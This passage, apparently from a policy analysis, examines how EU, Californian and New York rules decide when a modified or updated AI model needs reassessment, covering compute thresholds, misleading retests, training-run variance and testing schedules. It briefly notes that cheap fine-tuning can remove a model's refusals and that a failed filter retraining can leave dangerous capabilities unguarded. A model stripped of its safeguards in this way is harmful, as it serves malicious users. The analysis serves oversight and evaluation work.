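The fine-tune in the first row is substantial. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^22 operations are enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than fifty times the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their much smaller filtered models, and removing refusals takes far less training. Modifications far below the line can therefore change what a model will do for a malicious user.

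The rule uses a fraction because training a larger model on a given amount of data takes more computing power. A fixed number of operations would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The rule's main purpose is to spare the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary uses from becoming providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the cases in which modifiers do become providers as exceptional, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

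The rule was also never meant to decide when a model needs another test. The European Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the line will change the risk, so the modifier should take over responsibility. This implies that the original provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Together with the Code's elicitation standard, this makes the company that trained the model responsible for small but dangerous fine-tunes. The company is probably the right party to hold responsible, since someone who fine-tunes a model to build a weapon is unlikely to notify the AI Office.

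Still, computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A company that spends 40% of the original computing power on teaching a model more languages may add no danger, while another could make the model more dangerous by using 0.03% to train it on laboratory protocols. A better scaffold isn't counted because it uses no training compute. Three companies could also modify a model one after another, each adding 30% of the original computing power. None of them would reach the threshold, although the final model would have been trained with almost twice the original computing power.

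If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power went into a model with systemic risk, the threshold falls back to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The $5 million project in the table would then make its sponsor a provider. Oddly, whether the sponsor has a provider's duties would depend on whether the original developer had disclosed how much computing power it used.

The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore argue that a fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, even if the compute used was far below the one-third threshold. A company would have trouble predicting this from the threshold alone.

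Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which evaluators test both versions and measure how differently they behave. They could compare the models' abilities in separate fields, or compare their answers question by question. The second method can detect changes that don't affect the average score. Suppose two versions each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but each gets 20 right that the other gets wrong. They have the same score but differ on 40 questions. The drawback is that somebody must run the tests before knowing whether the law requires them, while a modifier can count operations with almost no effort.

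Regulators could also consider what the modifier is training the model to do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring original developers to watch for fine-tuning on data about weapons and revoke the access of customers who do it. This would catch some dangerous changes that take little compute. It works only if customers fine-tune the model through the developer's service, so it offers no protection once the weights are public.

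### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the example above would face the EU's strictest rules but would not be covered by SB 53.

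Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, these large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report.

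New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed earlier that year required a written safety protocol before deployment and an annual review of it. The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach, including reports on new and substantially modified models.

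California lets a company define "substantial modification" to fit its own technology, and the public can check whether the company follows its definition. But a company that defined the term purely by training compute could give its model a powerful new scaffold without publishing a new report. The EU's Code lists new tools and longer reasoning as examples of changes that may require a full assessment. The Code is also stricter about the assessment itself, because SB 53 requires developers to describe their tests but does not set a standard for elicitation.

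Few other places have anything comparable. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### When only the format changes

All these rules assume that a retest can show whether a model's capabilities have changed, but a retest can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems. They submitted each answer to an automatic judge exactly as the model had written it. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

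The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display it properly. The judge tried to run the marks as part of the program and rejected the answer. Many readers took the result as evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed on 70% of the problems. With only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% could be partly luck, but performance certainly had not collapsed.

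The error is easier to see if the score is split into two factors:

*measured score* = *share of answers with correct code* × *share of those that the judge can read*

| Version | Correct code | Readable by the judge | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 70% | 14% | 10% |

In dispositional terms, the model still had the capability, but the formatting marks masked it in this test. Anyone who copied the code out of the chat window would have gotten the full benefit.

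If the task had tested a dangerous skill such as writing exploits, a company that made this mistake would have underestimated the danger. When it compared raw scores under the EU's rule for similar models, the June version would have looked much safer than the March version. A later update that dropped the formatting marks would then appear to gain 60 percentage points, and might trigger a full assessment even though the model had learned nothing.

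Evaluators can guard against this by reading a sample of the failures, as the Code's standard for rigorous tests suggests. They should also keep the old version and retest it alongside the new one, since the testing software may have changed as well. If a score changes sharply, they can try several output formats and compare each version's best result.

### The same training, a different result

Even a developer that repeats its training exactly can get a different model. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (October 2026), Choi, Kang and Ahn reported on 2,124 runs in which they fine-tuned models to detect invented answers. They used 36 "recipes", each a combination of base model and amount of data. They ran each recipe 59 times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like which examples the model sees and in what order.

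With one recipe, most runs produced a detector that was about 97% accurate, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were hardly better than guessing. A company that tested only one model would have had roughly an 80% chance of seeing a success, and might then have assumed that the next version, trained the same way, would work too. To show with 95% confidence that a recipe fails less than 5% of the time, a developer needs about 59 runs without a failure.

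Developers rarely report how results vary between training runs. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models and found only three that gave results from more than one run. None stated how often training failed.

The researchers studied models of up to 14 billion parameters on a narrow task. They counted models that turned out too weak, but did not measure how often a run produces an unexpectedly dangerous one. The finding is more directly relevant to safeguards, because many content filters are similar fine-tuned models. A collapsed detector may flag nothing, which looks the same as having nothing to flag. If a company retrains its filter and the run fails, the filter no longer masks the main model's dangerous capabilities, even though that model's weights have not changed. A retest that covers only the main model would not detect the failure.

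### How often to test again

Fully testing every update would be very expensive. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A company that updates its model every two weeks makes 26 updates a year, so evaluating them fully one at a time would take 520 business days, about twice as many as there are in a year. The company could run several evaluations at once, but each update would still wait about four weeks. Some updates would fix security flaws or make jailbreaks harder, so delaying them would reduce safety as well as cost money.

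Testing too rarely is dangerous even if each update is unlikely to matter. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of greatly increasing a dangerous capability. Suppose a full evaluation always detects such an increase, while a light test detects it 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless updates.

| Policy | Full evaluations a year | Chance that at least one dangerous update goes out undetected |
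|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every update | 26 | 0% |
| Light test of every update, with a full evaluation after an alarm | About 3 | 5% |
| Full evaluation every six months and nothing in between | 2 | 21% |

On these invented figures, light tests remove most of the risk and require one more full evaluation a year than the six-monthly schedule. This is a good argument for the EU's combination of light tests and full assessments, and for OpenAI's reliance on automated tests. But the argument depends heavily on the 80% figure. A light test with no questions about the skill that improved will miss the change however often the company runs it.

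The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which it has postponed, reduce the number of assessments in another way. Changes that a provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning while in use. If the same rule applied to general-purpose models, a company could get approval once for a range of updates. But it would first have to show how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can show this and doubt that one will arrive soon.

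According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a system can also move into a stricter legal class because someone uses it for a high-risk purpose it was not designed for. A schedule based only on software updates would miss this change.

Light tests also have to compare each update with the last version the company tested fully. If they compare it only with the previous update, small increases in capability could add up to a large one without setting off an alarm.
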